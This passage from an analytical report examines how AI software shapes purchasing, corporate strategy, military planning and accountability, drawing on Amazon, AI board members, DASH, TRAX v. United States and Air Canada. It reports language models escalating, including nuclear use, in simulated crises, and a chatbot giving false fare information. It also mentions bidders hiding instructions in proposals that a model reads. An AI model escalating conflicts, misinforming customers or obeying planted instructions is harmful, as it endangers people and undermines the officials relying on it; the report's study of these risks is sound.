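Supporters of human review reply that organisations can design it better and test whether it works. Green would presumably welcome the tests, since his own proposal demands evidence. They disagree about what happens after a bad result. If a hospital finds that its buyer catches only a quarter of mistakes, it can change her job, improve the software or stop using it. But it can also keep requiring her signature because that is useful in a dispute.

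Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the software's has some of the best experimental support. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. Taken together, the three reduced overreliance more than simply showing an explanation did, though participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Green also accepts that first opinions can help. The drawback is that the buyer has to do the whole task as if she had no software. She may also keep her own answer when the software's is better, as many of Dell'Acqua's recruiters probably did.

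A hospital can measure the catch rate by planting mistakes in the buyer's queue and removing any she misses before the orders go out. Airports similarly add images of fictitious weapons to the X-rays their screeners see. If the buyer catches 25 of 100 planted mistakes, her true rate is probably between 17% and 34%, well below the 48% she needs in the earlier example. The planted mistakes must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the measured rate will be too high. A second person also needs to check a sample of her changes, because planted mistakes don't measure how many correct orders she spoils. Planting mistakes is a sound way to measure the catch rate, but whether it makes buyers more attentive still needs testing.

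The evidence for limits on caseload is indirect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks may have increased overreliance. Although a limit can't ensure that a doctor reads each file, it can prevent an insurer from credibly claiming that one doctor read 121,000. At 50 claims a day, reviewing the 300,000 claims Cigna rejected would have taken 6,000 working days.

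Requiring reviewers to record their reasons has weaker support. In research that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites, people who knew they would have to answer to others for a decision showed less automation bias, so written reasons may help if somebody reads and questions them. In Green's view, an agency should test written reasons before relying on them. They are also easier to fake now, because a reviewer can ask a language model to write a plausible reason for whatever the software recommended.

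A hospital may gain most by choosing which orders the buyer reviews. The buyer in the first example catches 25% of mistakes and spoils 2% of correct orders, so her review reduces errors in any group of orders where the software is wrong more than about 7.4% of the time. Suppose the software gives each of 10,000 orders a confidence score, and the 1,000 with the lowest scores contain half of its 400 mistakes. If she reviews only those 1,000, she corrects 50 mistakes and spoils 16 correct orders. That leaves 366 wrong orders, compared with 400 without review and 492 when she reviews all 10,000. The hospital would still have to check a random sample of the other 9,000, because the software can give a wrong order a high confidence score.

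## Whether strategists have been displaced

An organisation that lets software handle its weekly orders may displace its buyers but none of the strategists who set its goals. It can also keep all its strategists, with their titles and salaries, after software has started to determine which options they choose between. Job cuts alone are therefore not enough to judge whether strategists have been displaced. It helps to ask who frames the options, how often people depart from the software's recommendation, and whether the organisation could still decide without it.

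### Three tests of displacement

Whoever writes the list of options strongly influences the choice. If a hospital wants to depend less on one glove factory and its software suggests three others, the board may debate those three and never consider using fewer gloves. The board can check for this by recording whether a person or the software proposed each option. If people regularly add options, and the board sometimes picks one of them, people still do much of the framing.

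The number of departures from the software's recommendations is harder to interpret, because a planner who changes nothing may simply agree. What matters is how often she gives way when she disagrees:

share of disagreements in which she gives way = 1 − changes made / disagreements

Suppose planners change 30 of 1,000 software recommendations. If they would have chosen differently in 40 cases, they deferred to the software in a quarter of them. If they would have chosen differently in 300, they deferred in 90%, and the software is in effect making the decisions. A firm can estimate how often planners disagree with the software by asking them to record their own choices for a random sample before they see its recommendations. Deferring may be sensible where the software is better, so this test shows who decides but not whose choices are right.

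To test whether software has displaced its strategists, an organisation can switch the software off for a week. If a hospital places 3,000 orders a week and its four buyers can each handle 150, they will manage only 600. That is a staffing problem, which the hospital can cover for a while by ordering only what is urgent. It has a worse problem if the buyers can no longer work out how much to order, or if nobody remembers why the software treats running out of stock as nine times as bad as having too much.

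### Amazon's retail planners

Amazon's retail staff used to forecast demand, order stock and negotiate prices with brands. Under a programme called "Hands off the Wheel", the company moved these tasks to software over several years, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times (2018). Staff could easily override the software at first, according to *Amazon's White-Collar Retail Managers Cede Power to the Machines* in MH&L News. A manager who heard that a brand was planning an advertising campaign could order more of the product. PYMNTS reported that Amazon discouraged overrides as the software improved.

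This was a loss of discretion, though none of these reports gives an override rate. Even a very low rate at Amazon would not show that staff agreed with the software, because staff whose managers discourage changes may disagree and do nothing. Knowledge of a brand's advertising campaigns is the kind that helped merchants at the spare parts chain improve forecasts for growing products. Amazon could keep much of the value of this knowledge by asking brands to enter their campaigns in a form that the software reads, but the manager would then have no part in the task.

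The journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Amazon employees for his 2020 book *Always Day One*. In his TheWrap article *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, a former employee recalls asking at a meeting about the programme's targets whether staff should look for other jobs, since they were "working ourselves out of a job". The presenter eventually conceded that people would be less involved. The programme later spread across the whole retail organisation, and forecasting, pricing, purchasing and inventory planning became partly or fully automated.

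Accounts of what happened to the staff differ in emphasis. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon's automation goes white collar* describes a retail team that had shrunk. Kantrowitz argues, according to a summary published by Amazon, that the purpose of the automation was to free people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs. He found that many former retail managers had become product or programme managers. Both accounts can be true, because a team shrinks even if its members move to other jobs in the company. Amazon had more than 16,000 corporate vacancies in 2018, so it had jobs to offer them. But a growing company can absorb displaced planners much more easily than a hospital with a fixed budget.

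Amazon has since become less reassuring about office jobs. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce over the following years. The company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. These figures are poor evidence of whether AI has displaced planners, because they cover many kinds of work and Jassy attributed the October cuts to the company's culture, not AI.

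Neil Ackerman, a former Amazon executive, told Bloomberg that "computers know what to buy and when to buy", but this describes routine choices. Somebody still had to decide which businesses Amazon should enter, how much it would pay to avoid empty shelves and how much margin it would sacrifice for growth. In March 2020, for example, Amazon temporarily stopped accepting most non-essential goods from outside sellers into its warehouses to make room for household staples and medical supplies. That changed the purpose of the whole system, a decision Amazon could not have made by forecasting demand.

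The software therefore displaced Amazon's planners from most of their routine work and the small judgements within it, while senior managers and the people who design the software gained influence. Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted this shift of power for judgements that managers can specify in advance. Amazon sells so many products that it could hardly return to ordering by hand, so it depends on the software for routine orders even if people still set its strategy.

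### Seats on the board

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, owns much of the country's energy, transport and mining industry. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) announced that an AI system called SKAI had become an independent member of its board "with voting rights". SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and has access to the board's decisions since 2008. Formally, this goes further than Albania's AI minister, because the boards of such funds approve share sales, large loans and acquisitions.

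It is doubtful that SKAI can legally vote. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, notes that Kazakhstan's company law allows only a natural person to be a director. The fund replied to minority shareholders that under its own special law the government elects the board. Ospanov answers that this law determines who elects the directors, but not who is eligible. Directors also may not delegate their duties, yet somebody has to give SKAI its documents and sign any absentee ballot for it.

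That last problem has probably already come up. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election in September 2025. The board met in person only five times that year and held its other 16 meetings by absentee voting, so SKAI must have taken part in at least one absentee meeting. Who completed the ballot, and on what instructions, matters more than SKAI's title.

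The fund and its companies have also described SKAI more modestly. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as one of eight members but counts only four, all human, as independent. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft 2026 listing document for the state railway company, calls it an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis". When all seven other members vote, SKAI's vote could change a result only if they split four to three.

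At its first meeting SKAI mostly reported figures. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), it reported that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and predicted that the fund would greatly exceed its annual target. The same account gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, against 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The earlier figures are odd because they show fewer contracts than producers. This may be a misprint, but a director ought to ask about it before relying on the growth figure.

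Nothing in these records suggests that SKAI set the agenda or that its vote decided an outcome. The fund could show otherwise by publishing how SKAI voted, what it recommended beforehand and whether the other directors changed their minds.

An AI system can influence a board's decisions without having a vote. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board in February 2024. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence board observer appointed by International Holding board of directors* lists risk assessment and support for strategic planning among Aiden's duties, and Board Agenda's *How forward-thinking boards are using AI* (2025) reports that its contributions go into the minutes. An observer that assesses the risks of every acquisition before the directors discuss it may shape more decisions than a voting member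 that only reports totals. IHC claims that Aiden helped its board manage risks and find opportunities from its first meeting, but this is weak evidence because IHC is promoting its own system.

IoD NZ's *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026) describes a different arrangement at a family-owned European company almost 200 years old. Its board faced two major decisions and used AI to question the assumptions behind the directors' answers rather than to supply answers. The directors still frame the decisions this way, provided they have written down their options before they consult the system. But the approach depends on the software challenging them, and Board Agenda warns that AI often avoids contentious debates.

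### Experiments on strategy

Software could displace strategists even if no board has let it do so yet. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, tested whether it could write a business strategy. They took ten plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European start-up accelerator, gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem, and had it write the solution, the market analysis and the plan for reaching customers. To make the comparison fair, they corrected the spelling and grammar of the entrepreneurs' plans. Then 250 people with investment experience rated the plans without knowing which ones GPT-3.5 had written.

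The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' originals. Raters recommended the originals for the accelerator 57% of the time, and the AI versions five percentage points more often. The AI versions scored higher only for plans that the accelerator had rejected. In every case a person had chosen the problem, and that choice is arguably the most strategic part of a business plan.

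In a second study, they had the model score 138 plans from a start-up competition, and its scores correlated with those of the competition's investor judges at 0.52. They also report that the model agreed with the investors more closely than individual investors agreed with one another (0.51 against 0.25). That comparison favours the model because it compares the model's average score with the investors' average, which contains less noise than any one investor's score. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, found the same benefit from averaging. In two studies of 60 business models each, single evaluations by language models were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble those of human experts.

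Agreement with experts is only useful if the experts are right. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided this problem by testing predictions of outcomes that nobody yet knew. They chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, and had started after the language models' training data ended. The models compared every project with every other, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. So did 346 managers recruited online, while three investors with MBAs ranked the projects under supervision.

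The researchers then compared each predicted ranking with the real one, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models passed 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. Of the 435 possible pairs among the thirty projects, the best model ordered about 344 correctly and the best human forecaster about 261. Neither averaging several forecasts nor combining people with AI beat the best model alone.

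This is the strongest evidence so far that language models can outdo managers at a forecast that matters to strategy. Some of Gemini's lead over the other models may be luck, since the researchers could identify the best model only after seeing the results, but several models beat every human result. The choice of task is a more serious limit, because Kickstarter projects finish raising money within weeks and the public's taste for gadgets is well represented in the text that models learn from. A hospital deciding whether to rely on one country's factories may wait ten years to find out whether it chose well. Neither the models nor the people chose which projects to consider. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, the models beat people at prediction, but the experiment did not test judgement.

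People who consult a model may not benefit from its forecasts. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, showed nearly 300 executives and managers the recent share price of Nvidia, the chip maker, and asked them to predict it a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to one another, after which everyone could revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. Discussion with colleagues made forecasts more cautious and more accurate.

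More than most studies, this experiment fits the view that people lose their judgement to software, because the executives changed their minds in the wrong direction and felt surer afterwards. But it compared ChatGPT with discussion, not with thinking alone, and all the forecasts were for one share, Nvidia, which had already risen sharply. Repeating the experiment with 50 companies would show whether ChatGPT makes executives too optimistic in general or only about Nvidia. Share price movements over a month are also nearly unpredictable, so a chatbot could make executives more confident but could hardly make their forecasts more accurate.

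Longer simulations are closer to strategy because early decisions restrict later ones. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) used a simulation in which a battery company gets about 80% of its revenue from an established technology and 20% from a new one. The player divides the research budget between them over eight periods. The researchers disguised the exercise so that models could not recognise it, and compared the results of 34 models with past results from 249 MBA students. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the students' average, and OpenAI's o3-mini came first. Later and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than those models and the students. They tended to make good profits from the established battery but invest too little in its replacement.

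How bad that is depends on how the score weights total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. Giving profit more weight would have favoured the later models, and a family that needs income from the company might reasonably do so. As in a tender, choosing the weights is the strategic judgement, and the researchers made it here, as a board would have to. Still, a board that wants growth should not assume that this year's model will plan for it better than last year's did.

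GPT-4o showed a related weakness in a 2024 simulation in which players ran a virtual company. It beat the best students and managers on almost every measure but handled market shocks badly, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Newer models have replaced all the models tested in these experiments, and results that reversed within a year could reverse again.

### Machines that draft military plans

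Military staffs separate the steps of a decision more explicitly than most firms do. A commander states the aim, the staff draft several courses of action, and the commander compares them and picks one. This separation makes it fairly easy to see which step software has taken over. In recent American projects, software has taken over drafting the courses of action.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced a project called Thunderforge in March 2025. Scale AI leads the project, and its partners include Microsoft and the defence company Anduril. AI agents are meant to help staff at the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific plan campaigns, allocate resources and test plans in simulated wars, under human oversight. The project's stated purpose is mainly speed, and the announcement contains no results. If the agents both draft the options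 and run the simulations that compare them, a commander could reject every option and still have seen the problem only as the software presented it.

The US Air Force has published some results from DASH, a series of experiments in which officers and software solve the same battle-management problems. In the second experiment, in 2025, software produced ten courses of action in about ten seconds, while a human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said afterwards that not all of the software's options were viable, Breaking Defense reported. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather.

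Checking for subtle errors uses up much of the time that the software saves. If an officer needs five minutes to check a plan properly, checking ten takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as the human team spent on its three plans. She could finish in ten minutes by checking only the two that the software ranks highest, but then the software's ranking determines which plans she considers.

Quality was much better in the third experiment. The Air Force reported that software worked up to 90% faster than people and that 97% of the best system's solutions were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes on average, and only 48% of their solutions passed. The 97% belongs to the best of the competing systems, so the comparison sets a winner against a human average. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one of ten plans is flawed is about 26% if the flaws are unrelated:

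1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

The 48% pass rate for people is low enough that the task may not have suited them, since operators who must work at a machine's pace on a new type of problem may do worse than a staff using its own methods. DASH provides good evidence that software can match or beat officers at generating tactical options quickly. Because the scenarios came with their goals already set, it provides little evidence about whether software could choose the aim of a campaign. So far, officers can still plan without the software, as the human teams in the experiments did.

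### Simulated crises

In simulations, researchers have also let language models make the decisions themselves. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a model control each of eight invented countries, which could negotiate, trade, arm or attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

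Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, repeated the idea with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose to give ground, even when losing badly, although they sometimes reduced the violence. The models reasoned at length about deception and about what the opponent believed, so the failures did not come from an inability to think strategically.

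GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A government that asked such a model for advice could therefore change the recommendation, perhaps without realising it, by adding a date to the request. Whoever writes the instructions would then have more influence over the result than the person who later approves it.

These simulations can't show how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government. The models may treat a game as a story and escalate because a peaceful ending is rarely interesting. The games also had no real casualties, and no generals or allies who could object. Twenty-one games between three models are a small sample, and the results depend on the few scenarios and the menu of actions that Payne wrote. Running 10,000 more games would measure the models' behaviour in his scenarios very precisely, but it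 wouldn't make the scenarios more realistic.

People also escalate in war games, so comparing models with people is more informative than a model's escalation rate alone. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with teams of experts simulated by OpenAI's models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on many broad choices but differed significantly on particular actions. A simulated staff could therefore look convincing in rehearsal and still act differently from the real one in a real crisis. None of this shows that a government has let a model choose in a crisis, and Thunderforge and DASH both leave the choice with a commander.

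### Whether skills fade

An organisation permanently fails the switch-off test once the people who could decide without software have forgotten how. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in 1983, but there is hardly any direct evidence of it from purchasing or strategy. To measure it, researchers would have to test how well planners decide without software before it is introduced and again some years later, and do the same with planners elsewhere who never had it.

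The closest case comes from accounting. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm gave up the software, employees found they no longer understood the task well enough to do it themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was working. As in purchasing, the staff had stayed formally responsible for the output throughout. The study covers only one firm, though, and its interviews can't establish how good the accountants had been to begin with.

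Medicine offers better measurements, but only as an analogy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In examinations performed without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth within months. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen also depends on trained attention, which may fade faster than a buyer's knowledge of which suppliers are reliable.

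A study of airline pilots bears more closely on judgement. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 pilots in a flight simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If purchasing is similar, a buyer who has supervised software for ten years may still fill in an order correctly but be slow to see that a supplier is about to fail. That would be the more damaging loss, and testing whether she can place orders by hand would not detect it.

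People who have never learned a skill face a different problem from those who let it fade. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice but scored 17% lower than the others in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. School mathematics is a distant analogy for purchasing, but organisations recruit many of their strategists from people who once did routine planning. Amazon's former retail managers brought years of buying experience to their new jobs, and new recruits can't get that experience in the same way.

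This last possibility is the most plausible way for software to eventually displace strategists, and the least studied. It would take a generation, because the managers who set the goals today learned the business before the software arrived. It also depends on people learning strategic judgement through routine work, which the Dutch purchasing experiments give some reason to doubt. Nobody has yet compared the strategic decisions of managers who once placed orders by hand with those of managers who never did.

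## Who answers for a decision that software shaped

A hospital must still answer for the gloves it buys, even if its buyers have forgotten how to order them. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Philosophers and social scientists have described several ways this duty can fall on nobody, or on the wrong person, when software is involved.

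### Gaps, crumple zones and sinks

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she could control it and knew roughly how it would behave. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, which leaves nobody we can fairly blame.

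Few of the known cases contain such a gap. Robodebt applied a fixed rule that lawyers had warned about, and in the humanities grants case two people typed the question that ChatGPT answered. A manager also doesn't need to foresee the exact mistake to be responsible for it. If she knows that language models hallucinate, she can expect an AI agent to invent a supplier's safety certificate sooner or later. The gap is more plausible when a hospital has tested an agent thoroughly and limited its spending, but the agent still fails in a way nobody has seen before. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that, but a court can still decide who pays, just as the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for a bite even if she was careful.

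In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that when an automated system fails, the blame can wrongly fall on an operator who had little control over it. She called this a moral crumple zone because the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it, as the crumple zone of a car protects the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

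In purchasing, the person blamed would be the buyer who approved the bad order. Most public cases don't fit this pattern. The Robodebt inquiry blamed senior officials and ministers, the Dutch government resigned, and Cigna's patients sued the company and not the doctors who signed. But journalists, judges or inquiries investigated these cases, and investigations tend to push blame upwards. Nobody would report on a hospital that quietly disciplined a buyer for missing one mistake among 500 orders. An organisation could check its own record by listing its worst software-assisted decisions and noting whom it disciplined and how much time that person had to review each decision.

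A third problem is the "accountability sink", which Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, described in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). It is an arrangement that passes a decision to a rule or system, so that people harmed by the decision cannot reach anyone with the power to change it. In 1999, for example, KLM airline staff at Schiphol airport shredded 440 ground squirrels that had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a policy written by managers who were not there.

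A process is a sink if complaints can't reach anyone who can act on them. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) came close, since its own employees couldn't see who made the final decision to cancel a contract. Robodebt was a sink for years, because a tribunal could cancel one person's debt but had no power over the rule. Davies's idea fits the evidence better than the other two, and it doesn't depend on AI, as the squirrel case shows. Software makes a sink cheaper to build and lets it handle many more people.

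A common reply to all three ideas is that whoever chose to deploy the system remains answerable. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued a version of this in 2015, saying that any responsibility gap would come from how people choose to assign responsibility, not from the technology. Even if a manager can't predict what an agent will order, she can decide whether to use it, what it may spend and when to switch it off. She has the kind of knowledge and control Matthias asked for, but of the deployment rather than the individual order.

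This reply is right about who ought to answer, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will. A minister may announce the system, a committee approve it, a vendor configure it and a department inherit it, and each can then blame the others. Those who made the choice may also bear none of the consequences, as when the Dutch tax authority paid its fine to the state it belonged to. Before the software goes live, an organisation can deal with the problem of shifting blame by naming one person who may switch it off. Outsiders can hold that person to account only if they can find out what the software did.

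### TRAX International v. United States

An American lawsuit shows how difficult that can be. The US Army wanted a contractor to run mission support services at White Sands Missile Range, a test site in New Mexico. It received three bids and in the end compared two, from TRAX International and from Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract. A source selection evaluation board listed the bids' strengths and weaknesses, and a more senior official, the source selection authority, made the decision. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) gives the results.

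| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |
| Management and staffing | 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 3 significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |

The Army had told bidders that quality would count for significantly more than price, and the official decided Southwest Range was worth the extra $29.4 million. TRAX protested to GAO, the federal audit office, which also hears complaints from losing bidders. The Army then admitted it had given TRAX the weakness by mistake. GAO still denied the protest on 14 May 2026 because it found that the error had not hurt TRAX's chances. The table supports that finding, since even without the weakness, TRAX would have had one significant strength to Southwest Range's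 five, with four strengths each.

TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims, a trial court for claims against the federal government. Its complaint argued that the weakness "appears to be a classic AI hallucination" with invented references to its bid, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026). The Army replied that the source selection authority had not used AI but, according to TRAX, refused to say whether the board had. The board's use mattered because, on TRAX's account, the authority had simply adopted the board's findings. If software had written some of them, its output would have become part of the final decision even though the official who signed it had not used the tool.

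National Law Review reports that an analyst had the job of testing FAST TRACK, an AI platform, to see whether the Army could use it in future competitions. The analyst tested it on the three live bids and produced an evaluation of each.

The government's account of what happened next changed during the case. At first it told the court that the board had looked at only one of the three reports, had found it "not useable", and had not treated the tool as reliable. Later declarations revealed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board. The government also claimed that the analyst had produced the reports only after the board had finished its evaluations. The judge thought this unlikely, given the reports' contents.

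The first dispute was whether the reports belonged in the administrative record, the material a court uses to review an agency's decision. The government argued that they did not, because nobody had relied on them. The judge held that the test was whether officials had considered the reports, and gave three reasons for including them. The reports compared the actual bids, so they were relevant to the choice. The analyst had probably produced them while the Army was still deciding. Officials had also seen them. Two had gone to people with a part in the decision, and the whole board had met to view the one on the third bidder, which counted even though the board disliked what it saw.

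This is a sensible rule, because an agency's lawyers can say afterwards that a document had no influence, and the losing bidder cannot check. Once the reports were in the record, the judge compared them with the Army's official evaluations. Several passages in the evaluation of the third bidder were nearly identical, sentence for sentence, to the AI report on the same bid.

The match doesn't quite prove that the board copied the software. The sentences would also look alike if the analyst had given FAST TRACK the board's finished text, or if the board and the software had both borrowed heavily from the bid. A log of when the analyst ran the tool and which files it received would quickly settle the matter.

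TRAX still lost. The AI reports overlapped little with the official evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range, and TRAX identified no error in the challenged findings that it could trace to AI. TRAX also asked the judge to defer less to those findings than courts normally do to an agency's technical opinions, because AI might have influenced the findings. The judge refused, holding that "more is needed", according to a second National Law Review article. The court publicly reissued the opinion on 22 September 2026.

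The ruling is fair to the Army on the evidence, but its test of shared wording detects only careless copying. An evaluator who adopts an AI report's opinion and writes it up in her own words leaves no overlap, and automation bias would probably look like that. TRAX, which sued, was not the bidder with the best evidence of copying. To win, it would have needed to show where a particular finding came from, and only the Army could have kept the records to show that.

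The government's lawyers may yet face sanctions. On 5 October the judge issued a separate order asking for more information about the government's declarations. Three days later Lyskawa (2026), in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions*, reported that a judge of the same court had told four government attorneys to explain why they should not be sanctioned over misrepresentations about the Army's use of AI to evaluate bids. The two orders are almost certainly the same. The order is not a finding of misconduct, and the attorneys may have repeated in good faith what the Army told them. If so, they could be in Elish's crumple zone, although lawyers have their own duty to check what they tell a court.

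The U.S. Court of Federal Claims has dealt with incomplete files before. Lieberman describes its 2021 decision in *Oak Grove Technologies v. United States*, in which it sanctioned the government over its handling of a record that had left out two documents, one of them about the removal of the evaluation board's chairperson. In an earlier dispute over a telecommunications contract, the court considered whether government lawyers had breached its rules on candour (*Ruling Regarding the Court’s December 5, 2016 Notice*). Judges therefore already have the means to punish the omission of an AI report.

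### American rules on who must judge

The White Sands competition followed part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases. Under section 15.308, the deciding official may use reports and analyses prepared by others, but the decision must represent her own independent judgement. She must also document her reasons, including why a better bid is worth a higher price. The government began a general rewrite of the FAR in 2025, so these requirements may appear under a different section number in newer competitions.

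The duty falls on one person at the end of the process. She can meet it by thinking hard about a list of strengths and weaknesses, even if software wrote the list and got some of it wrong. Federal policy allows only government employees to vote on an evaluation board, so an agency can't hand the scoring to a private contractor. An employee who pastes in a program's text still satisfies that rule, because the employee casts the vote.

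Federal News Network reported in August 2026 that no federal acquisition rule specifically governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. Ira Rushing, a lawyer it interviewed, thought agencies would now have to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed whatever the AI produced. In the ruling a few weeks later, the judge instead left the bidder to show that the AI had caused an error, at least for TRAX. The ruling came from a trial court and doesn't bind other judges, so another bidder with stronger evidence may do better.

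Alan Chvotkin, another lawyer, wants agencies to disclose in the invitation to bid whether they will use AI and for what. He distinguishes between checking that a bid contains the required documents and judging how good it is. A missing form is easier to verify than an opinion about a staffing plan, so a rule could reasonably let agencies use AI freely to check for documents but attach conditions to using it to judge quality.

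Disclosure also has drawbacks. A bidder who knows that a language model will read her proposal can tailor it to the model, for example by repeating phrases the model scores highly or hiding instructions in the file. The agency can reduce this risk by disclosing the kind of use without naming the model. Mandatory disclosure might also discourage officials from testing tools. That would be a loss if the tests were careful, but the Army could have run its test on bids from a finished competition.

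In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget set duties for agencies that use what it calls high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal.

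Whether scoring bids counts as high-impact is open to argument. Defense One (2026) describes the Defense Department as increasingly using AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations. But an agency can answer that its board made the decision and that the software's report was never a principal basis for it. The government took roughly this position on FAST TRACK. The memorandum also relaxes its requirements for small pilots that meet certain conditions, and the Army called its use of FAST TRACK a test. An agency therefore has some incentive to describe its AI as minor or experimental, and only a record of who read the output would show whether that is true.

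### What a losing bidder can use in Europe

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Its list includes software for hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding whether to grant or reclaim public benefits. A system like the Dutch tax authority's would probably qualify. Public procurement is not on the list, so a program that scores companies' bids is not high-risk merely because a public body uses it. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to systems on that list, so a company that loses a tender generally can't use it.

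Data protection law does not help most bidders either. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, but it protects people, not companies. It may therefore cover a self-employed translator who bids in her own name. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened this protection in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another firm draws strongly on the score in deciding. By the same reasoning, the rule could still apply to the translator's bid even if an official signed the decision.

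Ordinary procurement law gives a company better ways to question a decision, and it applies whether or not anyone used software. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a company that loses a bid for a contract above the value thresholds can ask why the public body rejected its bid and what advantages the winning bid had. Public bodies must document their decisions at every stage well enough to justify them, and keep those records for at least three years after the award. They must also wait before signing most such contracts, so that losing bidders have time to challenge the result.

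The directive has also long covered one kind of automated choice, the electronic auction. Before the auction, the public body must give bidders the formula that will rank them, so they can check the result. A public body that used a language model could publish the instructions it gave the model, but bidders could not work out their scores from them. The nearest equivalent would be to keep the exact version of the model and let an independent expert rerun it.

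### When a firm's software makes a promise

Firms have tried to disclaim responsibility for their software's output. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that he could apply for the reduction after he had travelled. Another page on the site stated the opposite, and the airline refused to pay. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

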